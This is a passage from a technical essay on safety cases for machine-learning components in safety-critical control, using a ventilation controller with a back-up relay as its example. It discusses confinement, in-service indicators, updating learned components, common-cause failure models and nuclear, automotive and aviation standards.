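Engineers can also keep unexpected inputs away from the component by confining it, as Bye suggests for the tank-level controller. In his view, confinement and testing determine what can go wrong and how likely it is, so the back-up systems only have to deal with the consequences.

Confinement can make a component's failure probability independent of the profile, though Bye doesn't state this explicitly. If engineers test every input the component can receive and find no failures, w(x) is 0 everywhere, so the failure probability is 0 for any profile. Such exhaustive testing is feasible for a small network that reads three thermistors, and a network that passes will respond correctly to the readings it gets even if the temperatures drift or an attacker chooses them.

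The requirement for such a controller would need to cover at least the following:

- The network receives only the three listed readings, each between 40 and 110.
- It keeps no memory of earlier readings, because otherwise testers would have to try whole sequences.
- Its only outputs are "on" and "off".
- If a reading is missing or out of range, the relay takes over.

The last rule matters because some designs replace an out-of-range reading with the nearest permitted value. A reading of 130 caused by a fire would then reach the network as 110, an ordinary value.

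Engineers can't test the intrusion detector exhaustively, but they can limit what it can do. They might let it raise alerts and slow suspicious connections, but not disconnect an operator. An attacker who triggers false alarms could then cause much less harm.

Bye leaves open how to decide when a system counts as confined and warns of hidden links. In his example, a language model that searches old event reports is an offline tool with little direct effect on the plant. If someone connects it to a system that advises control-room operators, it can influence the plant in real time. A confinement requirement should therefore specify who may use the output and for what purpose, and any new connection should trigger a review.

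### Checking the profile in service

Run-time monitors have to act within seconds, but some departures from the profile only show up over weeks. The safety performance indicators in UL 4600, the automotive standard, can detect these. Each compares a measurement taken in service with a threshold, and crossing the threshold puts a claim in the safety case in doubt.

For the room that heats up quickly, the profile assumes that 20% of readings above 70 fall in the lowest range, up to 72. If that share rose to about 77% and the other two ranges kept their relative shares, the total failure probability would reach 0.001, based on the estimates from the invented tests. The team could set the indicator at 50%, where the total would be about 0.0007, to leave time to investigate before the controller exceeded a limit of 0.001.

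This indicator depends on the thermistor, so it could miss drift in that sensor. A second indicator could track the difference between two thermistors, and a third could count how often the relay takes over. If the safety case assumes one takeover a year and the relay takes over three times in a month, something is wrong, even if the cause is still unknown.

Indicators are much less useful against attackers, because a successful attack may leave nothing to count. They also can't prevent the first failure from a condition nobody listed.

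### Components that update themselves

Some components keep adjusting their weights in service. Valiaveedu notes that this can compensate for drift in sensors and equipment. He expects the operability evaluation to stay largely unchanged, depending on the learning architecture, but wants engineers to map each update against the component's initial operation.

The operability rules can stay the same. The fan must still run above 70, and the relay must still act at 80. But the evidence that the network follows the first rule came from tests of the old weights, and learning can make a component worse. If the network takes its "correct" answers from a thermistor that is drifting low, it learns the sensor's error. An intrusion detector that relearns normal traffic every night might come to accept an attack that grows slightly each day.

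Some earlier evidence can carry over if engineers measure how much the component has changed. The new version can be wrong only where the old version was wrong or where the two disagree, so:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + disagreement rate

Suppose an image classifier may be wrong on at most 1% of images. In testing, the old version made no errors on 600 labelled images, which shows with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.5%. If the new version gives the same answers as the old one on 600 fresh images, which need no labels, then the two versions disagree on fewer than 0.5% of images, again with 95% confidence. Together, these results show with at least 90% confidence that the new version meets the 1% limit.

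With this shortcut, a useful update may fail the comparison, because corrected mistakes also count as disagreements. Testers can then label only the images on which the versions disagree and check whether the update fixed more errors than it introduced. The inequality also holds only if both rates refer to the same profile. If the component updated itself because its inputs had drifted, the old version's error rate on the new inputs is unknown, and the team needs new labelled tests.

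A requirement for the comparison might read:

> The component shall learn on a copy that does not control the equipment. Before an updated copy takes control, it shall pass every operability test and meet the original failure limit in each input range, at the original confidence. The test inputs shall include recent ones from service and exclude any used in training. The team shall compare the copy with the version first approved and review every case above 75 in which only that version switches on the fan. If the copy fails any check, the current version shall stay in control.

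Learning on a copy gives testers a fixed version to examine, which they wouldn't have if the weights changed after every reading. Each update is compared with the version first approved because small changes add up. If each weekly update were only compared with the previous week's version and allowed to change 0.1% of the answers, up to 5.2% could change in a year without any update failing.

Frequent updates also weaken the tests. A component exactly at its limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If a team tests 52 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is about 93%. A project with weekly updates therefore needs a higher confidence level for each test.

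F3269 is meant to let developers upgrade an untrusted component after certification with few changes to the certification, because the trusted parts keep the system safe. That works only if the new version doesn't trigger the trusted parts much more often. Suppose the relay fails on one demand in 1,000. If the network lets the room reach 80 once a year, the relay fails about once in 1,000 years. If an update makes this happen every week, the relay fails about once in 19 years, even though the relay and its rule haven't changed. The comparison should therefore also limit how often the updated version triggers a takeover.

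Bloomfield and colleagues point out that delaying an update is sometimes the greater risk, for example when the version in use has a known critical flaw. They suggest releasing updates in phases. A team with a thousand equipment rooms could install an urgent fix in ten of them first, with the relay's threshold lowered to 75, and continue testing before extending it to the rest.

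## How do the two kinds of requirement fit into one safety case?

The ventilation system now has pass-or-fail rules, failure limits, an input profile and a back-up relay. A reviewer still has to see why these are enough to keep the equipment from overheating. The safety case provides that argument, which needs both kinds of requirement.

### An argument for the ventilation system

The hazard is that the ventilation stays off until the room reaches 85, where damage begins. If the owner can tolerate this in one overheating episode in 10,000, the top claim is:

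> In fewer than one in 10,000 overheating episodes in this fast-heating room, the controls will fail to command the ventilation on before the air reaches 85.

The fan motor and its power supply need a separate claim. For the controls, an invented argument might look like this:

| Branch | Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operability | When thermistor B reads 80 or above, the relay energizes the ventilation within one second | Tests on either side of 80; wiring inspection |
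| Operability | If thermistor A's signal is lost or out of range, ordinary code energizes the ventilation | Tests with the sensor unplugged and with false readings |
| Functional | The network leaves the ventilation off until the room reaches 80 in fewer than 1 episode in 1,000 | 3,000 independent test episodes without a failure |
| Functional | The relay fails to close on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000 | Service records for that model |
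| Functional | At most 1 in 20 of either device's failures has a cause that also disables the other | Search for shared parts; replay of network failures |
| Assumption for both | The room heats up as the stated profile describes | Three months of logged readings; a weekly check in service |

The relay needs both kinds of requirement. The rule defines what it must do, and the service records indicate how often it will stick. If the relay fails to act on a reading of 80.1 in a test, it has broken the rule and engineers have to repair it. The claim about the network may still be true after one failed test episode, but the team would need a longer test to support it.

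Both branches depend on the assumption about the profile. The network's failure probability holds only for that profile, and the relay's threshold of 80 depends on how fast the room heats up. If the weekly check shows that the room has changed, the team has to re-examine both the relay and the network.

The argument must also use consistent units. The network's earlier limits applied to individual readings, but the top claim is about episodes. Multiplying together the failure probabilities of individual readings would give the wrong probability for an episode, because a frozen network repeats its mistakes, so the testers run whole episodes.

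Combining estimates also reduces confidence. If the team establishes each of the three functional claims at 95% confidence, its confidence that all three are true may be as low as 85%.

### Where the York process fits

AMLAS, the York process for assuring learned components, provides an argument template for each stage of the work. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to their context, assumptions and evidence. The process is mainly for components that developers train on labelled examples before installation, and the paper places large language models outside its main focus.

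Their worked example is a car that must recognize stop signs. The scoping stage produces three requirements that don't depend on the technology. The detector must find a sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The next stage turns these into two requirements on the network:

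- **Performance:** the mean average precision, a standard score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, is at least 0.90.
- **Robustness:** the network still reaches 0.90 as rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign vary over stated levels.

Each kind of requirement has its own claim in the argument. The robustness requirement applies the performance limit to each named condition, much as the ventilation table has a limit for each range of readings. The stated levels of these conditions give 1,728 combinations, and one of the data requirements is to include samples of every viable combination.

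Both are functional requirements. AMLAS takes the requirements on the wider system as given, and its templates include an explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers have identified them correctly. In the ventilation argument, AMLAS could therefore support the claim about the network's failures, but the team would have to argue for the relay and the lost-signal rule elsewhere.

A score of 0.90 doesn't ensure that a detector meets the original stop-sign requirements. A detector that finds 90% of signs, never finds the others and makes no false detections scores 0.90 and passes, although it misses twice as many signs as the original requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues recognize that the threshold needs justification, but they propose showing that position errors large enough to fail it would also violate the 1.2-metre limit. That would show that the threshold isn't needlessly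 strict. The safety case needs to show the reverse, that any detector which violates the 1.2-metre limit also fails the threshold.

The profile also needs attention. In the example, the car will drive in the UK but the images come from Germany, so the team removes images with irrelevant signs. The remaining images still show roads where people drive on the right and most signs stand on that side, so a network could learn to expect signs there.

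Paterson and colleagues also want verification data to over-represent difficult cases, which is a good way to find faults. To support a functional claim, though, the team has to weight the results by the input profile or run a separate test on randomly drawn inputs. AMLAS already attaches a description of the operating environment to its top claim, and that description could include the profile.

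### Kläs and colleagues' two criteria for acceptable risk

Kläs and colleagues also split the argument in two, but both of their branches concern how much risk is acceptable. One branch shows that the component meets a numerical target, which can come from an existing safety standard or from a comparison with the risk people would face without the system. The other shows that developers have reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

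The ALARP branch matters when the target is easy to meet. For example, the ventilation controls might already meet the limit of one episode in 10,000 when an engineer notices that a cheap second power supply would prevent most of the remaining failures. The numerical target gives the owner no reason to install it, but ALARP does. This branch can also include design reviews and analysis, which remove faults but don't estimate how often the remaining ones will cause a failure.

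For the numerical branch, Kläs and colleagues return to their stop-sign component, whose probability of an unsafe miss must be below 0.002. They set the confidence at 99.99%. If testing were the only consideration, the network could miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. They then add other considerations one at a time and recalculate the highest failure probability that testing may leave open:

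| Consideration added | Highest permitted failure probability from testing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0020 |
| The component is outside its intended scope in 0.05% of uses | 0.0015 |
| A run-time check catches at least 30% of unsafe misses | 0.0021 |
| A GPS check catches about half of the out-of-scope uses | 0.0025 |
| One label in 1,000 is wrong | 0.0015 |

Kläs and colleagues treat every out-of-scope use as a failure, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope. For the same reason, they advise against claiming a success rate for software that looks for unfamiliar inputs. A GPS check is different because engineers can estimate how often a car will cross the German border and how reliably GPS will detect it.

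In the example, the total probability of an unsafe miss slightly exceeds the target of 0.002. To estimate the run-time check's success, Kläs and colleagues suppose that the network misses about 200 signs in 100,000 images and that the check catches 85 of those misses. At 99.99% confidence, 200 misses are compatible with a failure probability of up to about 0.0026, which is above the permitted 0.0025 even before accounting for label errors. The total probability of an unsafe miss is then about 0.00206.

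The method is still useful because it quantifies part of an assumption. The ventilation team could allow for one episode in 5,000 being outside the profile's range and count all such episodes as failures. That would use 0.0002 of the network's 0.001, so the team would need about 3,750 test episodes instead of 3,000. This allowance covers conditions outside the range, but not a change in how often conditions within it occur.

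### Looking for gaps with the five fault areas

An argument can be sound and still leave out a requirement. Valiaveedu lists five areas in which faults can arise, and a team can use them to look for omissions. The table applies them to a version of the ventilation network that forecasts the temperature and starts the fan early:

| Fault area | What could go wrong | Missing requirement |
|---|---|---|
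| Prediction | The forecasts are too low, so the fan starts late | Over any 30 days, ten-minute forecasts shall average no more than 0.5 degrees below the temperature then measured. |
| Detection | The network decides correctly, but its command never reaches the fan | If the fan does not confirm a start within two seconds, the controller shall sound an alarm. |
| Monitoring | The relay's threshold no longer suits the room | Before anyone adds equipment to the room, an engineer shall recalculate the threshold. |
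| System health | The relay sticks and nobody notices | A technician shall test the relay every month. |
| Human factors | Someone switches the relay off after a needless start and forgets about it | Any bypass of the relay shall end automatically after eight hours. |

Valiaveedu divides some of the areas further. For detection, he distinguishes failing to notice a hazard, misclassifying it and failing to signal it. His example of misclassification is a ship that mistakes an iceberg for floating debris and speeds up instead of turning away. For monitoring, he includes limits that should change with conditions, such as the state of the sea. These subdivisions help because a team that thought only about missed hazards could easily overlook a failure to signal one.

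The argument depends on the relay test. If the relay sticks on average once in 50 years and a technician tests it once a year, it stays stuck for about six months before anyone finds out. The chance that it is stuck on a random day is then about 1%, ten times the claimed limit. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.0008, which meets the limit. The NRC report on digital controls shows the same pattern. For a processor in a digital safety system, the estimated failure probability is 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ if faults can stay hidden for 31 days, but 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ if staff check every 12 hours.

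None of the five areas deals directly with two devices failing for the same reason. This gap is surprising because Valiaveedu promises in his abstract to treat AI as a "dependent failure mode" instead of assuming independence. He later argues that weaknesses in the data and model spread through every other area, but he doesn't work out how this affects the probability of failure.

### When failures are shared

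With each failing on one episode in 1,000, the network and the relay would fail together on one in a million only if their failures were independent. A simple way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model, which the NRC report describes. It assumes that a fixed fraction β of each device's failures comes from events that disable both. This β has nothing to do with the β in a beta distribution. With p as the failure probability of each device:

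P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of the failures are shared, the first term is 10⁻⁴ and the second is less than 10⁻⁶. The result is about 100 times as high as it would be with independent failures, and almost all of it comes from the shared events. It slightly exceeds the ventilation system's limit of one in 10,000.

The NRC report collects values of β from an offshore safety handbook, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Idaho National Laboratory and Nordic researchers. The table applies some of them to two devices that each fail on one demand in 1,000:

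| β | Probability that both fail | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Offshore handbook, hardwired safety systems |
| 0.05 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | EPRI's proposal for digital components |
| 0.21 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Idaho study, logic processors in a reactor trip system |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | Nordic studies, identical software in both channels |

Much of this rests on judgement as well as data, and none of the values was worked out for neural networks. The last row is the most relevant to a team considering a second copy of its network. Two copies with the same weights and the same input make the same mistakes, so the second offers no protection against errors in the network.

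Training a different network on the same data helps less than it may seem to, because both networks can learn the same labelling mistakes. If they also share a thermistor, a fault in it would affect both.

Two networks can fail on the same episode even if different teams train them on different data and connect them to different sensors. Suppose one episode in 100 is difficult, perhaps because someone has left a door open, and each network fails on a tenth of the difficult episodes and never on the others. Each network's failure probability is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³. Even if the networks fail independently of each other on difficult episodes, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴. A β of about 0.1 would give the same result, but a search for shared parts would not reveal this dependence.

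Testing each device separately doesn't show how often they fail together. To estimate that, the team could run the network through about 60,000 simulated episodes, collect the 60 or so that it gets wrong, and replay those on the real relay. If the relay worked in all 60, the team could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20 of the network's failures also defeat the relay. Someone would still have to check the drawings and maintenance procedures for shared causes that the replay would miss, such as a common power supply or a technician who miscalibrates both thermistors.

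The NRC report also distinguishes failures shared by redundant digital channels from a single digital failure that affects several pieces of equipment, such as the failure of one network that controls the fans in ten rooms. The analysts recommend including that connection explicitly in the risk model instead of representing it with a β.

### Missing records for digital controls

Plant records should give better values of β, but an analyst can't tell whether two failures shared a cause without knowing what caused each one. In the industry database that the NRC report examined, the cause is unknown for 433 of 489 hardware-related events (88.5%) and 109 of 178 software-related events (61.2%).

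US plants must also report safety-significant events to the NRC. Those reports usually explain the cause more fully, but there are few of them. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, found 43 events involving digital controls among 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023. They selected events by keyword and then by judgement, but don't report how often different reviewers would have agreed. They consider the causes recorded in the industry database more useful for choosing what to investigate than for estimating probabilities.

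To fill in the missing demand counts, analysts could borrow the counts for the valve or pump that a digital device controls, but the NRC report warns that this would leave out devices with no recorded failures. For example, if 100 controllers each act 1,000 times and five of them fail once each, the true failure probability is 5 in 100,000. An analyst who sees only the five controllers that failed would calculate 5 in 5,000, which is 20 times too high.

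The NRC report proposes that plants record an identifier for each digital device, along with its demands and running hours. For learned components, plants would also need to record which version of the weights was in use. Otherwise analysts could combine the successes of one version with the failures of another.

### What nuclear regulators accept

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out principles shared by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC). The regulators describe the document as neither requirements nor guidance. They thank Valiaveedu, then at the NRC, among other colleagues.

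The three regulators state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that testing alone can't provide significant assurance of safety for most AI systems. This is a serious obstacle for the functional branch of the ventilation argument. Their position is too strong as a general statement, because engineers can exhaustively test a small network with three inputs, but it is much closer to the truth for a network that interprets camera images.

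The regulators prefer to base safety on the design of the whole system. If conventional equipment restricts an AI component's inputs and outputs, and every permitted output is safe, an unexpected failure may do no harm. They also recommend the simplest suitable technology and several independent layers of defence. They want developers to choose measurable indicators of a model's performance, but they don't explain how to convert these into a failure probability for a safety case.

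A reviewer who follows these principles might give the ventilation network no credit. The controls would then fail whenever the relay did, on up to one episode in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. If the owner added a second relay, both would fail on about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ of demands, using the offshore handbook's β of 0.03 for hardwired systems. This meets the limit without any claim about the network.

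Even then, the network would need a limit on how often it lets the room reach 80. The regulators give a similar example, in which an AI system with no direct safety role analyses maintenance records and mistakenly recommends less work on a plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can lead to a reactor trip that puts unnecessary demands on the safety systems.

The regulators also sort AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. If a failure could seriously affect safety and people have no time to check the output, either the AI component must work or a more robust system must cope with its failure. The ventilation network belongs in this group if the room contains safety equipment, and the relay is the more robust system. An AI product installed at several reactors could also fail at all of them for the same reason.

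According to its page on preparing for AI, the NRC has since reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides to see whether they can accommodate the technology. It concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient, although some areas might need clarification or further guidance. The page doesn't specify whether a licensee should show that a component follows input-output rules, that it meets statistical performance requirements, or both.

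### Standards for cars and aircraft

The automotive standard UL 4600 leaves developers to choose and justify the rules and failure limits in their safety case. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, was still a proposal when Kläs and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper. The International Organization for Standardization published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. Developers who use it derive safety requirements over a defined range of inputs and support them with an assurance argument.

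In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works with them. Under this guidance, applicants define the operational design domain (ODD) and quantify how well the model's performance will carry over to new inputs. EASA began consulting on a formal regulatory proposal in November 2025. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing a process standard, ARP6983, which was still a draft in 2025.

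The table compares what each document expects:

| Document | Input-output rules | Statistical performance over a domain |
|---|---|---|
| Three nuclear regulators' paper | Yes, especially limits on inputs and outputs | Performance measures, but no failure probability |
| NRC page on its 2024 review | No position stated | No position stated |
| UL 4600 | Developers choose and justify them | Developers choose and justify it |
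| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Yes, with limits chosen by developers |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Yes | Yes |
| SAE ARP6983 | No final text in 2025 | No final text in 2025 |
| DO-178C | Yes | No |

DO-178C, the established standard for aircraft software, includes safety monitoring among the design measures that can limit the effects of a software fault. Valiaveedu writes that the aerospace industry updated DO-178 with version C to consider fallback and deterministic mechanisms, which is misleading because DO-178B had already included safety monitoring in 1992. The main additions in DO-178C, published in 2011, were supplements on software tools, model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods.

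Under DO-178C, developers mostly demonstrate that they have traced each requirement to the code, tested it, and measured how much of the code the tests exercise. This suits the code that handles a lost signal, and the relay's logic if it is in software, but not the network, because no line of its code implements the rule about 70. An aircraft developer could therefore use DO-178C for much of the operability branch, but would need to agree separately with the regulator on how to support the network's failure probability.
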